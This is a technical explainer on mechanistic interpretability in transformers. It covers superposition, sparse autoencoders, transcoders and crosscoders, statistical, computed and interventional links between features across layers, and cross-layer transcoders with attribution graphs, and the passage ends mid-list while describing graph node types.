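# Reading multi-step computations from cross-layer feature interactions in transformers

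## Features, layers and what it means to link them

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer revises a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text. Training sets the billions of weights in those layers, and no engineer writes the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that procedure from the model's internal activity.

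One line of this research breaks the activity at each layer into "features", units that often match a recognisable concept, and looks for links between features at earlier and later layers. Researchers hope these links show the intermediate steps of a computation. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could first retrieve Texas and then go from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned a shortcut in training from the wording of the question to the answer. The answer is "Austin" either way, so the output alone is not enough to tell which happened.

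### The forward pass of a transformer

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. It starts by replacing each token with a vector, its embedding. Each transformer layer then makes two additions to that vector, one from an attention layer and one from an MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update for the vector *x* at one token position roughly as follows:

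*x*′ = *x* + (the summed outputs of the layer's attention heads)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

Both lines only add to *x*, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Layers read from it through a linear map and write to it by adding a vector. What one layer writes remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, one more linear map turns the vector into a score for every token that could come next.

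Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head reads from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and writes a weighted mixture of what it read into the vector at the current one. Separate weights determine which positions a head reads from and what information it moves. An MLP layer compares the vector at each position with the weight patterns of thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which is near zero when the match is poor, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the vector at that position. When a model answers a question about Dallas, an attention head has to move the information about Dallas to the position where the answer will appear, and MLP layers can transform that information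 before or after the move.

### Superposition, and what a feature is

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to use as units for reading an MLP layer. In image models, some neurons do respond to one clear thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little.

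Features can share a dimension with little interference if they are rarely present together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each equal to 1 with a small probability *p* and to 0 otherwise, are stored in a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.01 it recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout can recover at most half, however rare the features are, so the nonlinear cut-off at zero is needed to recover more.

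Training alone can lead a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

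*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives a more realistic demonstration. The researchers trained a five-layer model on children's stories and gave each MLP layer 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time. These neurons were fairly readable. The researchers then trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, and the mixing appeared. A typical neuron in the smaller layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse ones. One such neuron combined a sparse neuron that is active on "own" and promotes body parts, another active on "they" that promotes verbs, and a third active on "upon" that promotes expressions of time. This shows how a mixture that looks senseless can be a compressed version of readable neurons, but the model is tiny and the compression was deliberate, so the figure of 150 is weak evidence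 about large models.

A feature is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify. They also considered defining it as a property that humans understand, which is too narrow because a model may use properties that nobody has named. They leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Work on links between features mostly uses an operational definition, in which a feature is a direction or unit, found by a sparse dictionary method, that is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept. This definition does not guarantee that the model itself uses the feature as a unit.

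### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most of the features in this literature come from two dictionary methods. One is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct a vector of activity from some point in the model using only a few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, the pattern that activates it, and a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features inactive on any given input.

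A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It takes in the *input* of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's *output*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc), and predicted output = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the rows of *W*enc are the encoder vectors, the columns of *W*dec are the decoder vectors, and *z* lists how active each feature is. The transcoder is a much wider MLP layer with far fewer active units, and it can replace the original. It models what a layer computes, whereas an SAE models what the layer represents. In a review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues distinguish more generally between decomposing a model's representations and decomposing its computations, and argue that representations alone do not explain how a model does anything.

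Transcoder features and SAE features are about equally readable. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The advantage of transcoders is that they let a researcher say more about how features are linked. An SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect changes with the input. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. That experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether it is inactive in some sentences where the Polish surname feature is active. With a transcoder, a researcher can at least start looking for answers in the fixed weights.

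Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse model to check the two methods against a known answer. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer, each with exactly the right number of features, and compared the decoder vectors with the output vectors of the real neurons. The average similarity to the closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. The SAE matched the neurons poorly even though its task was easier, since it only had to reconstruct its own input. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the units the model uses. The transcoder's match was also imperfect, although it could have matched the neurons exactly in this case.

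Researchers may also have dismissed neurons too early. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders and found that many features are near copies of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such copies account for more than half of all feature activity. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as readable as transcoder features, but their weaker activations had mixed meanings. The remaining transcoder features were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. However, they did capture some things that neurons miss. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase about three quarters of the time, and the best neuron almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open whether the model itself treats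 those phrases as units.

### Three kinds of link

To read a computation from features at several layers, we need to know when a relation between an earlier feature and a later one shows a step of that computation. Researchers use "link", or a similar word, for three different relations.

A statistical link means that two features, such as a "Dallas" feature at an early layer and a "Texas" feature at a later layer, tend to be active on the same passages across many texts. A computed link means that the earlier feature's output feeds the later feature's input. In this example, the vector that the Dallas feature adds to the residual stream points partly along the pattern to which the Texas feature responds. An interventional link means that changing the earlier feature changes the later one. For instance, when a researcher switches off the Dallas feature in the running model, the Texas feature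 becomes less active.

For transcoder features at the same token position, the computed link has a simple formula, which Dunefsky and colleagues derive:

contribution = *a* × (*d* · *e*)

Here *a* is the activation of the earlier feature, *d* is its decoder vector and *e* is the encoder vector of the later feature. With an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.4, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later feature's input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so only *a* varies with the text. When the features sit at different positions, an attention head has to carry the output between them, and the product also includes the head's weights and the strength of its attention. In a cross-layer transcoder, the contribution is a sum of such terms because a feature can write to many later layers.

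Two features often have one of these three relations without the others. They can be active together because a third feature drives both, as when the word "Dallas" activates a Texas feature and an unrelated feature for American football. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that features that are never active on the same input can still have a large dot product. This happens because millions of features share one residual stream, and some of their directions overlap by accident. Such a connection exists in the weights but never affects what the model does.

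Interventions get closest to cause and effect, but a change to one feature spreads along every route, including routes through other features, so a drop in the later feature does not show that the earlier one feeds it directly. The computed link isolates the direct route, but only in the transcoder, which is a stand-in for the model and may reach the same output by other means. (Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the stand-in uses the model's own steps.) Because each relation makes up for a weakness of another, careful studies compute the links first and then intervene on the original model to see whether the predicted changes occur.

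Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale, which helps in judging what a given link supports. At the lowest level, some readout can recover the feature from the model's activity to some degree. At the fifth, an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed. At the sixth, an explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions that were not used to build it. Statistical links belong near the bottom of the scale. A successful intervention on a single prompt can reach the fifth level, and many published findings go no higher.

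### What counts as a multi-step computation

A computation has more than one step when one layer writes an intermediate result to the residual stream and a later layer uses it to compute another. In the Dallas case, an early layer would have to write a representation of Texas, and a later layer would have to read both that and the request for a capital, then write a representation of Austin.

Some tasks require this structure. Ameisen and colleagues show why with an example from addition. Suppose a single feature reads two numbers directly from the residual stream and should be active whenever they add up to 5. Its input is the sum of one contribution from each number, and it is active when that input is positive. If the input is positive for both 1+4 and 2+3, then the total over those two cases is positive. But 1+3 and 2+4 use the same four contributions, so their total is the same, and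 at least one of them must also be positive. The feature would then wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. No single feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in general, so the model needs an intermediate step.

In other cases the evidence for several steps is weaker than it looks, because a chain of features across layers can arise in other ways. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on dictionaries that span layers, lists three reasons why a feature may span layers: it emerges in stages, it persists in the residual stream, or MLP layers working in parallel build it together. Persistence alone can produce a complicated diagram. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computation with three features and one step, in which two MLP layers together combine two features into a third and all three then remain in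 the stream. Separate SAEs at five successive layers would find 13 features connected by many arrows, most of which would mean only that a feature is still present.

Strengthening is the case most easily mistaken for a sequence of steps. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one of the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied showed a path of seven features in a row, all for Copenhagen. Each link in that path may be a computed link, with the earlier feature feeding the later one, but the path produces no new result. Comparing the features' directions does not reliably reveal this repetition. Lindsey and colleagues found that the direction representing a feature often drifts from layer to layer while the feature keeps responding to the same inputs.

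Parallel computations can also look sequential because layers are ordered. Each layer reads the same residual stream as the layer before it, plus what that layer added. If it doesn't use the addition, the two layers are working in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues found something close to this in an 18-layer model completing "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One group of features, activated by "plays" and "sport", promoted sports in general, while another, activated by the name, promoted basketball. Suppressing either group changed the output a great deal but had a much smaller effect on the other group, as expected if both groups contribute to the answer and neither feeds the other.

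## Links inferred from co-activation and similarity between layers

Researchers usually train a separate SAE at each layer, and each SAE's features come out in arbitrary order. Feature 500 at layer 4 therefore has no particular relation to feature 500 at layer 5, even when both layers represent the same concepts. To follow a concept through a model, researchers have to match features across layers. The methods that need the least compute check whether two features are active on the same text or whether their vectors are similar, but neither traces the computation between the layers.

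### Features that are active together

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared every feature in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with every feature one layer later. With 24,576 features per layer, that makes more than 6 billion pairs. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and scored each pair in four ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two activations follow a straight line. The other three scores only count whether each feature is active, meaning at 20% or more of its maximum. For an earlier feature U and a later feature D:

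- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency is the share of U's active tokens on which D is active too.
- Necessity is the share of D's active tokens on which U is active too.

If U is active on 100 tokens and D only on 50 of those, necessity is 1, and sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.5. We would expect this pattern when D is a narrower version of U.

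Many features carry over from one layer to the next. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as "passed through" if some feature in the next layer correlated with it at 0.95 or more. They chose this threshold by reading descriptions of paired features and judging whether each pair meant the same thing. A feature for panic reappeared at every layer from 0 to 5, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at each step. But more than half the features at each layer had no such counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and in later layers the share rose to about 80%. To check whether the missing features were still in the next layer's vector but absent from its SAE, the researchers searched the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of them.

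Other features looked like logical combinations. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. They also found OR-like cases, in which a later feature was almost always active when either of two earlier ones was. But the scores support only one direction of implication in each case. High necessity means that the Estonia feature implies both earlier features, but an AND gate also requires that the two together imply the Estonia feature, which necessity doesn't measure.

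The researchers also saw features become more specialised. A layer-2 feature was active on "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related layer-4 feature was active only on evidence in court.

Rare features make all these scores less reliable. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer of the 10 million tokens, so a high score can be based on only a few tokens.

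### When one cause drives both features

More text would fix the problem of small counts but not that of common causes. In an invented model, the token "Paris" writes a direction into the residual stream, where it stays. Feature B at layer 5 reads that direction and activates at 3, and feature C at layer 10 reads the same direction and activates at 6. Neither is active on anything else. All four scores for the pair equal 1, and the formula C = 2B predicts C exactly.

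But suppose B writes in a direction perpendicular to the pattern C responds to, and no other feature carries B's output to C. Then the computed link between them is 3 × 0 = 0. Removing B leaves C at 6, because the "Paris" direction is still in the stream. In a second invented model, C reads only what B writes.

| Situation | B | C, if "Paris" drives both | C, if B drives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains "Paris" | 3 | 6 | 6 |
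| Text does not contain "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text contains "Paris", researcher removes B | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Someone who only records the model's activity on ordinary text sees the first two rows, which are identical in both models. The order of the layers helps a little by ruling out C as a cause of B within one forward pass at that position, but it doesn't rule out an earlier cause of both. Such causes are likely to be common in a transformer because all layers read from the same residual stream.

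Balcells and colleagues tested whether similarity scores predict causal effects by removing the earlier feature in a sample of pairs at each level of similarity. On average, the later feature changed more in pairs with higher scores, though they describe the relation between Pearson correlation and causal effect as weak, and Jaccard similarity predicted the effect worst. So co-activation is some evidence of a causal link. The removal test can miss real links, because if two earlier features are each enough to activate a later one, removing either alone changes nothing.

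### Matching features by their weights

Features can also be compared without running the model on any text. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) looked for the one-to-one pairing of two layers' SAE features that minimized the total squared difference between the paired features' weights. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a Google model whose published SAEs have about 16,000 features at each layer.

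Residual stream vectors tend to grow longer with depth, which complicates comparing features between layers. Each feature in these SAEs has a threshold below which its activation is zero, and the thresholds grow along with the vectors. Balagansky and colleagues divided each encoder vector by its feature's threshold and multiplied the decoder vector by the same number. This accounts for scale in the comparison without changing the SAE's output, and it improved the matches.

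They then had a language model judge whether the written descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. From there on, matched features stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. The poor early result may be due more to the SAEs than to Gemma, because the number of features active per token varied widely between SAEs, from about 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, the matched features predicted the next layer's activity better.

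Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matching by skipping a layer. They encoded the vector entering that layer, replaced the active features with their matches in the next layer's SAE, decoded the result and let the model continue. This did little harm from layer 10 onwards. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well in later layers and better in early ones, so the test mostly shows that a single later layer changes the residual stream very little.

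One-to-one matching also cannot represent a feature that splits in two or merges with another. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped that restriction and tried to work out where each feature comes from. They took a feature's decoder vector at the output of a layer and found its closest match, by cosine similarity, in three other places: the previous layer's output, the current MLP layer's output and the current attention layer's output. They call the three similarities *s*(R), *s*(M) and *s*(A), and read them like this:

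| Similarity to previous layer, *s*(R) | Similarity to MLP or attention output, *s*(M) or *s*(A) | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Already present, then processed by that part of the layer |
| Low | At least one high | New at this layer |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a "flow graph" for a concept. In a graph for particle physics, one layer-7 feature had a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 to its closest match at layer 6, a feature about dark matter. The MLP layer therefore probably introduced the layer-7 feature. The scores don't indicate which earlier features led the MLP layer to do so, because they compare what two features *write*, whereas a computed link compares what one feature writes with what the other *reads*.

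Laptev and colleagues checked the method on four kinds of text by testing whether a feature's matches were active when the feature was. The largest group of active features, which they labelled "From nowhere", had no active match. They suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors may explain this group. The mix of origins was unstable up to layer 5, fairly stable from layers 6 to 15, and increasingly dominated by carried-over features after that.

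Their removal experiments give some evidence that the matches reflect causal links. Removing a feature's closest match switched the feature off more often than removing a random one of its five closest matches. When a feature had several active matches, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. Even then, the feature often stayed active, which they take as a sign of causes that their method misses.

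### One dictionary for several layers

Matching features between layers would be unnecessary if all layers shared one set of features. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each feature has the same direction at every layer, so a researcher can see which layers it is active at for a given token.

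Lawson and colleagues found that features were mostly active over a narrow range of layers on any one token, although they had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers. Over 10 million tokens, a feature's spread was 54% to 88% of the spread for all features pooled together. On a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of that feature's spread over all tokens. A feature might thus be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, but rarely across the whole range on either.

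This seems to conflict with the many passed-through features in GPT-2 small. The drift in feature directions mentioned earlier would explain much of the difference, since a dictionary with fixed directions needs several features to represent one drifting concept. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with a learned transformation at each layer. This made features somewhat more persistent on single tokens, but the overall results changed little.

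Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, allow for drift. A crosscoder reads the activity *a*ₗ at every layer *l* and computes a single list of feature activations, *z*. It then reconstructs each layer from that list with a separate set of decoder vectors:

*z* = ReLU(Σₗ *W*enc,ₗ *a*ₗ + *b*enc), and predicted *a*ₗ = *W*dec,ₗ *z* + *b*dec,ₗ

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs between them. The lengths of the feature's decoder vectors show how strongly it is present at each layer. In an 18-layer model, most features peaked at one layer and weakened in the layers before and after it, often gradually. The crosscoder reconstructed the model's activations better than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but needed about twice the computing power to reach the same loss. Its better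 reconstruction with the same number of features suggests that many of the separate SAEs' features are duplicates across layers.

In the hypothetical example from the previous section, an ideal crosscoder would replace the 13 features and their many arrows with three features. That is much easier to read, but each feature has one activation for the entire stack of layers, so its activation alone doesn't show at which layer it became active on a particular token. Lawson and colleagues gave up on this design partly for that reason. In the invented model where B drives C, the two are always active together, so a crosscoder could also represent both as one feature and hide the real step between them.

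In some variants, each feature reads from only one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. This lets a researcher trace a layer-10 feature back to a layer-1 feature without passing through the copies in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from the model's actual mechanism.

### Predicting a later layer from an earlier one

An even simpler approach skips the features and predicts the later layer's whole vector from the earlier layer's, usually with an affine map, which multiplies the earlier vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. R² measures the fit and is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fitted such maps between selected layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B and found that they explained a large fraction of the variance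 in the later layer. In Gemma, the fraction fell as the layers got further apart.

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, scored the predictions for each later SAE feature by comparing the predicted and actual vectors along that feature's direction. For jumps of one or four layers into layer 10 of the model they studied, many features had an R² above 0.95. Scores were generally lower for longer jumps and in later layers, though at layer 21 they fell until the jump reached ten layers and then rose.

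Numbers like these may only mean that the residual stream carries information forward, not that most of the model's computation is linear. Suppose the later vector is the sum of the earlier vector, with variance 9, and an unrelated update, with variance 1. Using the earlier vector as the prediction leaves an error variance of 1 out of a total of 10, so R² is 0.9. But this prediction captures none of the update, which is everything the layers in between computed.

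*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) reports linearity scores close to 1 between successive layers in every transformer decoder tested, and that each layer's contribution is small compared with the residual stream. Linearity dropped significantly when the researchers subtracted the earlier vector and scored only the change.

Copying is only part of the explanation. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), fitted linear maps outperformed plain copying, most clearly in BERT, an older language model in which copying failed between most layers. A layer can pass on old information in a new direction, and an affine map will capture the change. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that MLP layers pass on many features this way, which would also help explain the drift. So a fitted map can outperform copying even when the layer adds no new conclusion.

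An overall R² can also hide failures. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) points out that a few dimensions with very high variance can dominate the score, so the median over individual dimensions is worth reporting too. Scoring each feature separately, as Szablewski and Masiak do, also helps, but their maps cannot distinguish a feature that the stream carried forward from one that a later layer built as a linear combination of earlier features, so they undercount new features. A low score does not establish that a feature is new either, because the maps use only the same token's earlier vector, and attention may have moved the feature from another token.

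Poduval and colleagues subtract the affine prediction from the later vector and train the later SAE on what is left, so that it doesn't have to relearn what an earlier SAE already represents. They add the prediction back to reconstruct the full vector. In Pythia, the resulting SAEs captured less of the total variance than ordinary ones (78–86% against 82–90%), but they preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received undisturbed input. In Gemma, using them to replace several layers in sequence raised the model's prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. The variance an SAE captures is evidently a poor guide to how well it preserves what later layers use. However, at the strictest sparsity settings in Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in sequential replacement, and they usually did better at removing a misleading attribute without damaging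 the rest.

### Learning a "causal" graph from activations

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to go from correlations between features to directed links. They ran questions from three reasoning benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA) through GPT-2 Medium, recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of 24, and averaged it over all the tokens in each question. For each benchmark, they trained an SAE with 256 features, exactly 13 active per question, and kept the 64 most frequently active features.

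They then fitted a set of linear equations that predict each feature from the others. They looked for a matrix **W** such that **C** ≈ **CW**, where **C** is the table of feature activations with one row per question. A nonzero entry *W*ᵢⱼ represents an arrow from feature *i* to feature *j*. One penalty limits the number of arrows, and another discourages loops. The finished graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows, about 6% of the possible entries.

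To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues defined a Causal Fidelity Score. They set a feature to zero, measured the average change in the features its arrows point to, and divided by the same quantity for a randomly chosen feature. A score of 1 is chance level. The averages over the three benchmarks were:

| How the features were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.654 |
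| Highest variance | 3.382 |
| Highest activation | 2.479 |
| At random | 1.032 |

The score is much weaker evidence than its name suggests. Meherab and colleagues set feature *i* to zero in their own fitted equations and never intervene on GPT-2 itself. In those equations, the predicted value of feature *j* changes by exactly feature *i*'s activation times *W*ᵢⱼ. The winning method picks features by their outgoing arrows, and the score then measures effects along those same arrows. Many random features have no outgoing arrows and therefore no effect, which pushes the ratio up to its cap of 10. The researchers conclude from the cap that 5.654 is a lower bound. They also suggest comparing only with random features that have arrows, a fairer comparison that would probably lower the score. The baselines are also simplified (the variance ranking stands in for causal tracing, an established method),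 and the researchers built and tested the graphs on the same 300 questions per benchmark.

"Causal" here can mean only that one variable helps to compute another in an equation fitted to data. Reading such an equation as a claim about real causes requires assuming, among other things, that there is no unmeasured common cause. That assumption is implausible here because the text of the question drives all 64 features. A more basic problem is that all the features come from layer 12, and GPT-2 computes the layer-12 vectors for all tokens from the layer before. No layer-12 feature can influence another during the same forward pass, so the arrows cannot be steps in the model's computation, however well they predict. At most they describe which concepts tend to go together in these questions.

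### Tracking concepts and proposing candidates

Similarity between layers is more useful for following a concept. Laptev and colleagues used flow graphs to find features related to scientific concepts at many layers, then suppressed them while Gemma wrote about theoretical physics. Suppressing related features across layers was better at keeping the topic out while preserving coherence than suppressing only the starting features. Amplifying features across several layers typically made a topic more prominent but sometimes made the text less coherent. Whether each feature is a new step or a copy matters little for this kind of control.

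Comparing layers can also expose wrong labels. One GPT-2 feature had an automated description as responding to a geographical location. Its near copy in the next layer, with a correlation of 0.992, had the label "the term 'ria'". Balcells and colleagues confirmed that the first feature was also active on "ria".

The other main use is to narrow down what to test. Balcells and colleagues could remove features for only about 1,100 pairs per measure, out of more than 6 billion, so any search for causal links needs a filter that takes little compute. Filtering for high necessity can discard real links. Many words besides "Dallas" can activate a Texas feature, so the Dallas feature has low necessity for the Texas feature even if the model does go from one to the other. Filtering for high sufficiency would keep this pair, but it would also keep pairs between Dallas and every other feature that is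 reliably active on mentions of Dallas, such as one for American football. Researchers can shorten that list by also checking the fixed weights between the features, and then intervene on the pairs that remain.

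## Attribution graphs and how a direct effect is computed

The fixed weights between two features show whether one can feed the other, but not how much that connection contributed on a particular prompt. An attribution graph, which is a diagram of one forward pass, adds this information. Most of its nodes are active features, and each arrow between nodes, called an edge, has a computed strength. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 as an extension of the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues.

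The older procedure, from Dunefsky and colleagues, works backwards from a single feature. It calculates how much each earlier feature and attention head contributed to that feature's input on one prompt, keeps the largest contributors, and repeats the calculation for each of them. These paths form a small circuit. Ameisen and colleagues use the same approach but let features write to several layers, add nodes for the transcoders' errors, and decide what to discard based on the whole graph instead of at each step.

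### Cross-layer transcoders

The ordinary kind of transcoder, which covers a single MLP layer, is also called a per-layer transcoder (PLT). A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts the outputs of all the model's MLP layers together. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*W*enc,ₗ *x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *W*dec,ₖ→ₗ *a*ₖ, summed over layers *k* = 1 to *l*

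Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream vector at layer *l*, *a*ₗ lists the activations of the features that read there, and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets an input to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The matrix *W*dec,ₖ→ₗ holds the decoder vectors that layer-*k* features use to write to layer *l*. In a three-layer model, a layer-1 feature has three decoder vectors and a layer-3 feature has one. A PLT has only the term with *k* = *l*.

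Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true MLP outputs, summed over layers. The sparsity loss sums over every feature *i* at every layer. In its formula, *d*ᵢ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and *c* are constants the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. It is 0.76 when the quantity in brackets is 1 and 0.995 when it is 3, so the loss approximately counts active features. Dunefsky and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the activations, so tripling a feature's activation tripled its penalty. The formula includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

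A CLT writes across layers, so it can replace a chain of strengthening, such as the seven Copenhagen features mentioned earlier, with features at a single layer. This shortens graphs but may hide steps that the model actually takes.

It also increases the compute needed for training. In a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as a set of PLTs, or about nine times as many for 18 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, trained on more text, would take about 3,844 hours. But they found that CLTs did as well as PLTs or better for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given quality.

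Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. About 88 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. They also trained a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. It had 235 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to an exact copy for one prompt

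A trained CLT can replace the model's MLP layers. The resulting replacement model computes attention as usual but adds the CLT's predictions to the residual stream in place of the MLP outputs. Errors build up with depth because an error at one layer changes the inputs to the next layer's features, and the CLT wasn't trained on such altered inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model. They used passages on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the two models matched about 50% of the time. The confidence filter removes the easiest tokens, so the rate on unfiltered text would probably be higher. Even so, the replacement model disagrees with the original on about half of the harder cases, so it can't be relied on to explain any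 particular prediction.

Researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (where each head attends and how strongly), the numbers by which it normalises its vectors, and the gap between the true and predicted MLP output at every layer and token position. In the local replacement model, they hold the attention patterns and normalising numbers fixed at their recorded values and add each gap back as a constant vector.

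The resulting model reproduces every activation and output of the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, since the correction vectors are specific to that input. The match is also no evidence that the CLT is accurate, because a CLT that always predicted zero would match just as exactly, with the corrections supplying the MLP layers' entire output. Judging the CLT requires comparing how much the features contribute with how much the corrections do.

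### Why a feature's input is an exact sum

The corrections make the local model accurate. Holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors constant lets researchers split a feature's input into separate contributions.

Normalisation is the simplest case. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size. Suppose one feature writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the model divides by the length of the total, which is 5. The next layer reads (0.6, 0.8). If we remove the second feature, the length drops to 3 and the layer reads (1, 0). The first feature still writes (3, 0), but its contribution has gone from 0.6 to 1, so its contribution depends on the second feature. If we keep dividing by 5, its contribution is 0.6 whether or not the second feature is present.

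Attention is also nonlinear, because a head mixes information from several positions in proportions that depend on the vectors themselves. With those proportions fixed, the head only multiplies each vector by constants and adds the results. The transcoder has already replaced the MLP neurons, which are nonlinear too. Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain between one feature's output and another's input, so each contribution can be computed separately and the contributions add up exactly. The target feature applies its threshold only after the contributions are summed.

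Because these values are fixed, a graph shows what information a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended where it did.

### The edge formula

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node for each token of the prompt.
- A feature node for each active feature at each token position.
- An error node for each correction vector, that is, for each MLP layer at each position.
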